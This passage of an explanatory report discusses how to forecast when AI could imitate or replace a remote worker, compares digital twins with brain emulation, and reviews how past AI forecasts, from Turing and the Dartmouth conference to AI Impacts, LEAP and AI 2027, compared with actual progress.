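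None of these dates is a forecast of when AI could imitate a particular person. Kurzweil and Kapor's test is about whether a computer can pass for human, which the human contestants can all do without being able to convince a particular person's family that they are that person.

The tests do suggest an earliest date for one demanding kind of imitation. Suppose a judge who knows the retired engineer, and who is also an expert at spotting AI, questions her and her digital twin for hours and can't tell them apart. The judge can't have recognized the twin as a machine, so the twin would also have passed an ordinary Turing test with that judge. A forecaster who expects AI to pass such tests in 2029 should therefore not expect a twin to pass this one any earlier. Less expert judges could accept a twin sooner. The engineer's former clients, for example, may not know what mistakes AI typically makes.

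### Copying the brain itself

Whole brain emulation would copy a person's brain, whereas digital twins learn from what the person has said, written or done. Researchers would have to scan the brain in enough detail to show its cells and their connections. They would then have to work out what each cell does and how strongly it affects the others, which the scan may only partly reveal. Finally, a computer would simulate the whole network and give it some form of senses and a way to reply.

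If it worked, an emulation of the engineer would have her memories as well as her habits. It could explain why she rejected a joint in a meeting that nobody recorded, whereas a twin built from her files could only guess. But a small error in interpreting the scan might produce an emulation that talks sensibly but has the wrong opinions about corrosion. Researchers would have to compare its answers with the real engineer's, and if scanning destroyed her brain, they would need to have recorded enough of her answers beforehand.

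Experts have given some indication of how likely this route is, but not of when it will succeed. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in early 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. It asked about digital minds, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience, and told respondents to consider only those whose lives could go about as well or as badly as a typical human's.

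| By the year | Median chance that a digital mind exists |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

The 2050 date is for digital minds, which must be conscious but need not resemble anyone. A perfect imitation of the engineer that experienced nothing would not count, so the date is not a forecast of when AI could copy people.

The most relevant question was what kind of system the first digital mind would be. The median answers were 15% for a brain simulation and 50% for a machine-learning system. The average answers were 18% for a brain simulation, 47% for machine learning, 12% for something else and 24.5% for no digital mind ever. These averages imply a slightly less than one-in-four chance that brain simulation comes first, if digital minds appear at all. The brain-simulation figures include simulations of animal brains and leave out human emulations that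 arrive after some other digital mind, so they are neither an upper nor a lower limit on the chance that anyone will ever emulate a person.

Respondents mostly doubted that emulation would come soon. They saw scanning technology, computing resources and hardware as obstacles. One pointed to the Human Brain Project, a large European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023, parts of which had failed to meet their ambitious goals. Computing power may be the smallest of these obstacles. The survey's comments include an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, roughly what a single advanced AI chip can do. But an emulation could need far more, because it might have to reproduce a lot of biology that a more efficient program would leave out.

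Respondents also thought that AI could speed up work on emulation, and that emulations, if they ever arrived, would probably do so in the distant future or after AGI. If they are right, emulation is unlikely to be the first way a machine replaces a remote worker, and when it arrives depends heavily on when AGI does. Automated researchers might quickly design a better scanner, but someone would still have to build it and test it on real brains.

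Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably includes too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. Very few of the 67 have probably worked on brain scanning, so their doubts about emulation are only modest evidence.

### What a forecast of imitation would have to specify

Someone might predict that an AI will be able to stand in for the retired engineer by 2030. In 2030, two reasonable people could disagree about whether the same twin fulfilled that prediction, for example because one asked her clients and the other asked her husband.

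An invented example shows how much this matters. The twin answers emails in her name. A client who has never met her notices something wrong in one reply in 200, a former colleague in one in 20, and her husband in one in 10. If each reply is independent and a judge notices a fraction *p* of them, the chance that the twin gets through *n* replies without arousing suspicion is

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Judge | After 5 replies | After 30 replies | After 300 replies |
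|---|---|---|---|
| Client | 98% | 86% | 22% |
| Former colleague | 77% | 21% | Almost 0% |
| Husband | 59% | 4% | Almost 0% |

Over 30 emails, the same twin would usually satisfy a client but almost never the husband. To do as well with him, it would have to make one-twentieth as many mistakes that he notices. If AI progress halved the number of these mistakes every year, that would take 4.3 years. Changing the judge from a client to a colleague would move a forecaster's date by 3.3 years, even if their view of AI stayed the same.

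Whether people who know someone well are harder to fool depends on the subject. The husband may know nothing about bridge joints and accept any confident answer about them, while the colleague would accept almost any story about a family holiday. It also matters whether the judges know they are in a test. Most people who receive a fake video aren't looking for one, which helps explain why researchers worry about imitation that would fail in an interview. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 83% of respondents in the December 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey said that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern.

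The forecaster also has to say what information the AI may use. A twin built from the engineer's published reports is much harder to make convincing than one built from thirty years of email. If her husband is the judge, he might ask what she whispered to him at their daughter's wedding. If neither of them ever wrote it down, a twin built from her files couldn't answer reliably, however good the AI is. A careful forecaster might therefore see a substantial chance that such a twin never passes, even if they expect AI to surpass human experts at everything else.

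It is better to have judges exchange emails with both the engineer and the twin, then guess which is which. Requiring that nobody notice anything wrong would be too strict, because real people also sometimes write replies that seem out of character. If the twin is perfect, the judges will be right half the time on average. With 100 guesses, however, chance alone could easily produce a result between 40% and 60%, and it takes about 400 guesses to narrow that range to between 45% and 55%.

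Few people have 400 close colleagues, and a colleague who judged the same twin dozens of times would learn its weaknesses. Testers could avoid both problems by making twins of 100 people and asking four of each person's colleagues for one guess apiece. They should choose the people at random, since a forecaster allowed to choose could pick someone with a huge archive and predictable opinions.

These conditions can be combined into a forecasting question that a test could settle. Testers choose 100 remote workers at random and give an AI each person's last three years of work emails and documents. Four close colleagues, who know about the test, exchange 30 emails with the person and 30 with the AI imitating them. The AI passes if at least 45% of all the colleagues' guesses about who is writing are wrong. By what year is there a 50% chance that an AI could pass, if someone ran the test? The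 phrase "if someone ran the test" keeps the forecast from depending on whether anyone pays for the experiment, although someone would have to run it to check the forecasts.

To test whether the AI could also do these people's jobs, the colleagues would have to send real work, and other specialists would have to check that the results were good enough to use.

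## How earlier forecasts have fared

Since 1950, people have published dates by which they expected human-level AI, and many of those dates have passed without it. Forecasts of narrower things, such as test scores and company revenue, can be checked much sooner. Most of the recent ones underestimated how fast AI would progress.

### Is AI always 20 years away?

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that machines would pass his test 30% of the time by 2000. Jones and Bergen's experiment suggests he was about 25 years too early. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference were more optimistic, and thought ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer towards machines that use language and form concepts. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examine the Dartmouth prediction as one of five cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

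Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for patterns in a database of 257 predictions about AI, the oldest from the 1950s. They could assign a date for human-level AI to 95 of the predictions. Experts disagreed widely, and their dates resembled those of non-experts and those of earlier predictions that had already failed. One prediction from 2011 was that AI would replace scientists and other "thinking professions" within a decade.

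The most common forecast was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, which seems to confirm the joke that AI is always 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also found no evidence for the theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. They argue that predicting when AI will arrive doesn't suit experts, because someone who predicts AI in 20 years may never get useful feedback, while a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether the forecast was right.

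The evidence for the joke is weaker than it looks, because people who announce dates in public may not be typical of their field. The database counts a 1970s survey of computer scientists by the AI researcher Donald Michie as a single prediction, though it covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980. Most of those surveyed apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right.

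Recent surveys also don't fit the joke that AI is always 20 years away. In AI Impacts' surveys, the expected date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has moved earlier, rather than one year later every year.

### AI Impacts' milestones

AI Impacts has also asked researchers about many narrower tasks, some of which AI can now do. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the 2016 and 2022 forecasts for 32 of these tasks with what had happened by 2023.

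The 2016 forecasts looked very good. Researchers had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. They appeared to have been 90% sure and wrong in only one case: AI still hadn't beaten the best players of the video game Angry Birds.

The 2022 forecasts were much worse, although researchers had six more years of evidence. AI reached nine milestones earlier than they predicted, and none on time or late. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had already happened when AI Impacts ran the survey. Researchers expected that by 2027 AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series, but the program Pluribus had beaten a former champion in 2019. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT reached another five milestones, which researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

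| Milestone | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
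| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 at the latest |

Alexander suspects that many researchers picked a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. In both surveys, they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten, and hard ones about 50. Someone who always answers "seven years" will look accurate only if asked about seven years before the event.

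He tested this idea by checking how far the dates had slipped between 2016 and 2022. Every date would have moved six years later if researchers always gave the same number of years, and none would have moved if they had fixed dates in mind and learned nothing new. The median slip was three years. Researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would master the tasks, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

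The 2016 forecasts also look worse now than they did in 2023. A milestone that researchers had forecast for 2066 could be counted as an error in 2023 only if AI had already reached it, so the early grading mostly tested their short-range forecasts. The mathematics forecast has since turned out to be at least 40 years too late.

Forecasters on Metaculus have done better, though they too seem to find AI hard to predict. Vasco Grilo, whose figures Alexander cites, compared the site's forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened. Metaculus beat the formula by an average of 1.25 points across all questions, but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI. This doesn't prove that AI is harder to predict than other subjects, because these particular AI questions may have happened to be harder.

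### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and related questions. FRI rewarded them for their own accuracy and for explanations that helped others forecast better. They made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

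Some of the questions were about AI's test results, and FRI could score those forecasts within three years. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts an 8.6% chance. AI reached that standard in July 2025. On three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, AI achieved results that superforecasters had given a 7% to 20% chance and experts a 21% to 44% chance.

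Superforecasters' usual caution about dramatic predictions may have made their AI forecasts worse. Most political questions over a few months end with little having changed, so people who do well on them learn to be cautious. That habit leads to errors when a subject is changing fast. The median superforecaster also gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving only by 2081, which a commenter on *The Case for AGI by 2030* cites as a reason to doubt early timelines. The superforecasters on FRI's later panel, LEAP, now give much earlier dates, though for a different definition.

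### Forecasts for 2025

In a survey by AI Digest, 421 people predicted AI's progress during 2025. They were very different from the superforecasters. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed their forecasts with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Test | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
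|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good, especially since most of the scores rose a lot in one year. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised two of the starting scores, SWE-bench to about 72% and FrontierMath to 24%, so some respondents had a better starting point than the table suggests. The largest error was on Cybench. Some people had expected companies to avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores for fear of attracting scrutiny.

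The same people did worse on events outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Applying the same growth to the true figure would have produced a forecast of about $22 billion, still well short.

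Forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

The forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Three of these questions had a clear outcome, and OpenAI raised the rating each time. The median forecasts were 65% for autonomy, 60% for cybersecurity and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Their average Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show a lack of skill, but the forecasters did not do as well on them as they had on the tests.

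People who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better overall than those who expected it by then, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This makes it hard to use a good one-year record to decide whose long-range date to trust. Epoch AI explains that people who expect HLMI later don't necessarily expect slow progress on tests. Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland, for example, disagreed mainly about how strongly high scores indicate progress towards human-level AI.

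Longer records exist but are hard to interpret. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Readers can't judge this record without a probability for each prediction. Getting about half right would be impressive if each had seemed to have a one-in-five chance, but poor if each had seemed nearly certain.

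### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

LEAP's panel includes far more established experts than AI Digest's survey, but several of its forecasts for the end of 2026 had already proved too low months before the year ended. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a panel member, compared the panel's forecasts and his own with the results.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Panel | Todd | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
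| FrontierMath score | Mostly below 32% | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | On average well below 23% | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | About 3 hours | 6 hours | Just over 3 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | No figure for these two alone | $100 billion by July 2026 |

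AI Digest's respondents predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025. Most LEAP members later predicted a lower score for the end of 2026, even though they had more information by then. The panel's greater expertise doesn't seem to have helped.

The time-horizon forecast suggests that some of the error came from expecting progress to continue at an older, slower rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, the rate METR had published in early 2025. More recently, the time horizon had been doubling about every four months. At that rate it would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast.

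The problem was apparent before the survey of experts had closed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May.

Todd says he made a similar mistake in early 2025. He couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so many of his forecasts were about halfway between the old and new trends. He also underestimated how much progress small gains in low test scores represented. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as significant as one from 10% to 20%, because the score doubles each time. If someone expects the score to keep rising by two points, their forecasts will soon be far too low.

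His revenue forecast was less successful and may have been too optimistic. His median forecast for the leading AI companies combined was $225 billion by the end of 2026. But he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

Todd is scoring his own forecasts, and he has a reason to favor his conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI. In March 2025 he wrote an article arguing that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He also chose which forecasts to include. But he reports his own errors in detail, and the results for FrontierMath and revenue are easy to check. His evidence that test scores rose faster than most people expected is therefore convincing, but his ranking of forecasters is less convincing because a different choice of questions could change it.

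### Mathematics

Forecasters' most dramatic error was about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054.

AI took less than two years to solve major open problems in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. In November Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Claude has since shortened the computer-checked version of that proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz.

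A human worked on the Riemann proof, so a strict judge might not count it as AI's work alone. Even so, the forecast was far off, because researchers had expected to wait almost 30 years and the dispute would be over how much of the work AI did in the second year.

A median can make an error look larger than it was, because people who say 2054 don't rule out an earlier date. Suppose a researcher thinks the chance is the same every year, and reaches 50% after 29 years. The chance within the first two years is then

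1 − 0.5^(2/29) ≈ 5%

The researcher should be surprised by a solution in 2026, but had given it some chance, with implied odds of about 20 to 1 against. Todd did little better, giving a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering very hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having ideas no one has had before.

Few people predicted this progress. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Others had been too optimistic, but by much less than the researchers were too pessimistic. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, includes one that AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, which was only nine months too early.

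Forecasts of remote work may not be wrong by a similar amount, because AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check, such as formal proofs. Still, many people wrongly believed that original mathematics needed a kind of insight that AI lacked. The fact that an office job feels difficult to people is not a good enough reason to believe the same about it.

### Company leaders' dates

Some forecasts were too early, including several by the heads of AI companies. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. According to a comment on *2025 in AI predictions*, he was probably wrong, though the true share may have been fairly high. His forecast was much closer for his own company. In January 2026 the head of its coding product said that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, according to Observer (2026).

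Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the last 18 months. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that what they say will happen in six months tends to happen in six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast fits this rule if it was only about Anthropic, but not if it was about all the world's programmers.

The rule is less useful for predictions further ahead. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research describes Anthropic as the only AI company with an official date for AGI. If this forecast could also take up to three times as long as stated to come true, the latest date is early 2031. Anthropic has a few months left to meet its original date but will probably miss it. AI has already done mathematics that would make any human famous, but powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, must be as good in most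 other fields. In late 2026, the best models still couldn't meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that AI was six to 12 months from doing most software engineering from start to finish. That deadline is also close. In October, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so he looks likely to be somewhat early again.

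Technology leaders can also be wrong for much longer. A commenter on *The Case for AGI by 2030* points out that in almost every year from 2015 to 2025, Elon Musk predicted fully autonomous Teslas within about a year. Even tripling his first estimate would have meant expecting them by 2018.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described the drop-in remote worker, has a better record so far. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of his major predictions from 2024. Three were on track, one was clearly wrong, two were open and two were too early to judge. The wrong one was that openly available models would fade, which has little bearing on his 2027 date for AGI. That date has not yet passed.

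### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* is easier to grade than most forecasts because it includes figures for what would happen along the way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared these figures with the results and calculated a pace for each, where 1 means that progress is on the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means that it is half as fast.

| Measure | Scenario | Result |
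|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The SWE-bench prediction fared worst of these. The score started at 72% and rose by 2.5 points instead of 13, about a fifth of the predicted pace. Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. To get this figure, they first averaged within categories, because seven of their 15 predictions were about computing power. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

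They graded the scenario's descriptions more generously. It correctly predicted that AI agents for personal tasks would struggle to find users while coding agents began to change programmers' work. However, it put the leading US company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and they estimated the real lead at two months at most.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from removing older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, so that the poor SWE-bench result no longer counted. The forecasters also listed several new errors. The scenario had predicted that in mid-2026 China would merge its AI projects and make them a much higher national priority, but it had done neither. Security at leading US companies was worse than in the scenario. The largest error was about public attention to AI, though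 the forecasters suspect they chose a poor measure of it.

The pace gives a simple way to adjust the scenario's dates:

new date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace

In the scenario, which began in April 2025, AI could do all coding by the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take about 2.3 years, which moves the date to mid-2027. At 60%, the date is early 2028. The adjustment is small because the original period was less than two years. The adjustment also assumes that progress continues at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, even when the scenario speeds up sharply.

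AI's effect on the speed of research, the most important measure, may now be ahead of the scenario. In August the forecasters thought it was well behind schedule, but in November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead. The estimate probably changed so much in three months because nobody could measure this effect well before METR's investigation. It could change again, because it depends on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

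The authors graded their own work and had to make judgements at almost every step, but they published their calculations, so readers can check most of those judgements. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. That is probably fair for technical progress and revenue so far, but the scenario's most surprising predictions are all about 2027.

Observer disagrees about the economy, arguing that the scenario expected disruption too late. It cites unemployment of 5.7% among recent US graduates at the end of 2025, compared with 4.4% overall. AI may have caused some of that difference, but the figures alone don't show how much. They are consistent with Todd's view that AI had not yet had a large effect on overall employment.

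### No test yet for remote work

None of these scores directly measures how well people can predict when AI will do any remote job. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of forecasts with known outcomes as one of the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters can't learn whether events they give a 30% chance happen 30% of the time if nearly all of their important questions are still open.

Until AI can do any remote job, every forecast whose date has passed will have been too early. A forecast of 2060 can't be proved wrong until the event happens or 2060 passes, even though a forecast of 2025 already has been. The many failed forecasts therefore give a biased picture, and they can't show that later dates are more accurate. For example, forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics looked safely cautious for years, until AI suddenly advanced and they turned out to be far too late.

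Recent forecasting errors are a reasonable basis for correcting today's dates only if those dates came from extending similar trends. LEAP's experts expected the time horizon to double every seven months, but it had been doubling about every four. If they chose 2050 for AGI by extending trends like that one, shortening their 24-year wait in the same proportion would move the date to about 2040. If they were thinking mainly of work that is hard to check, or of how reliable an AI must be before anyone can leave it unsupervised, faster progress on software tests might change their date very little.

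The recent errors are also partly related, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent errors would. FrontierMath scores, the time horizon and revenue all rose during the same 18 months, partly because the same models improved. A forecaster who expected fast progress in that period would have done well on all three without special insight into accounting or customer support.

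One of the first serious tests will come in November 2027, the median date that Kokotajlo gave in 2023 for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The result will provide little evidence about his skill, because even if his probabilities are well judged, half of his median dates should pass before the event happens.
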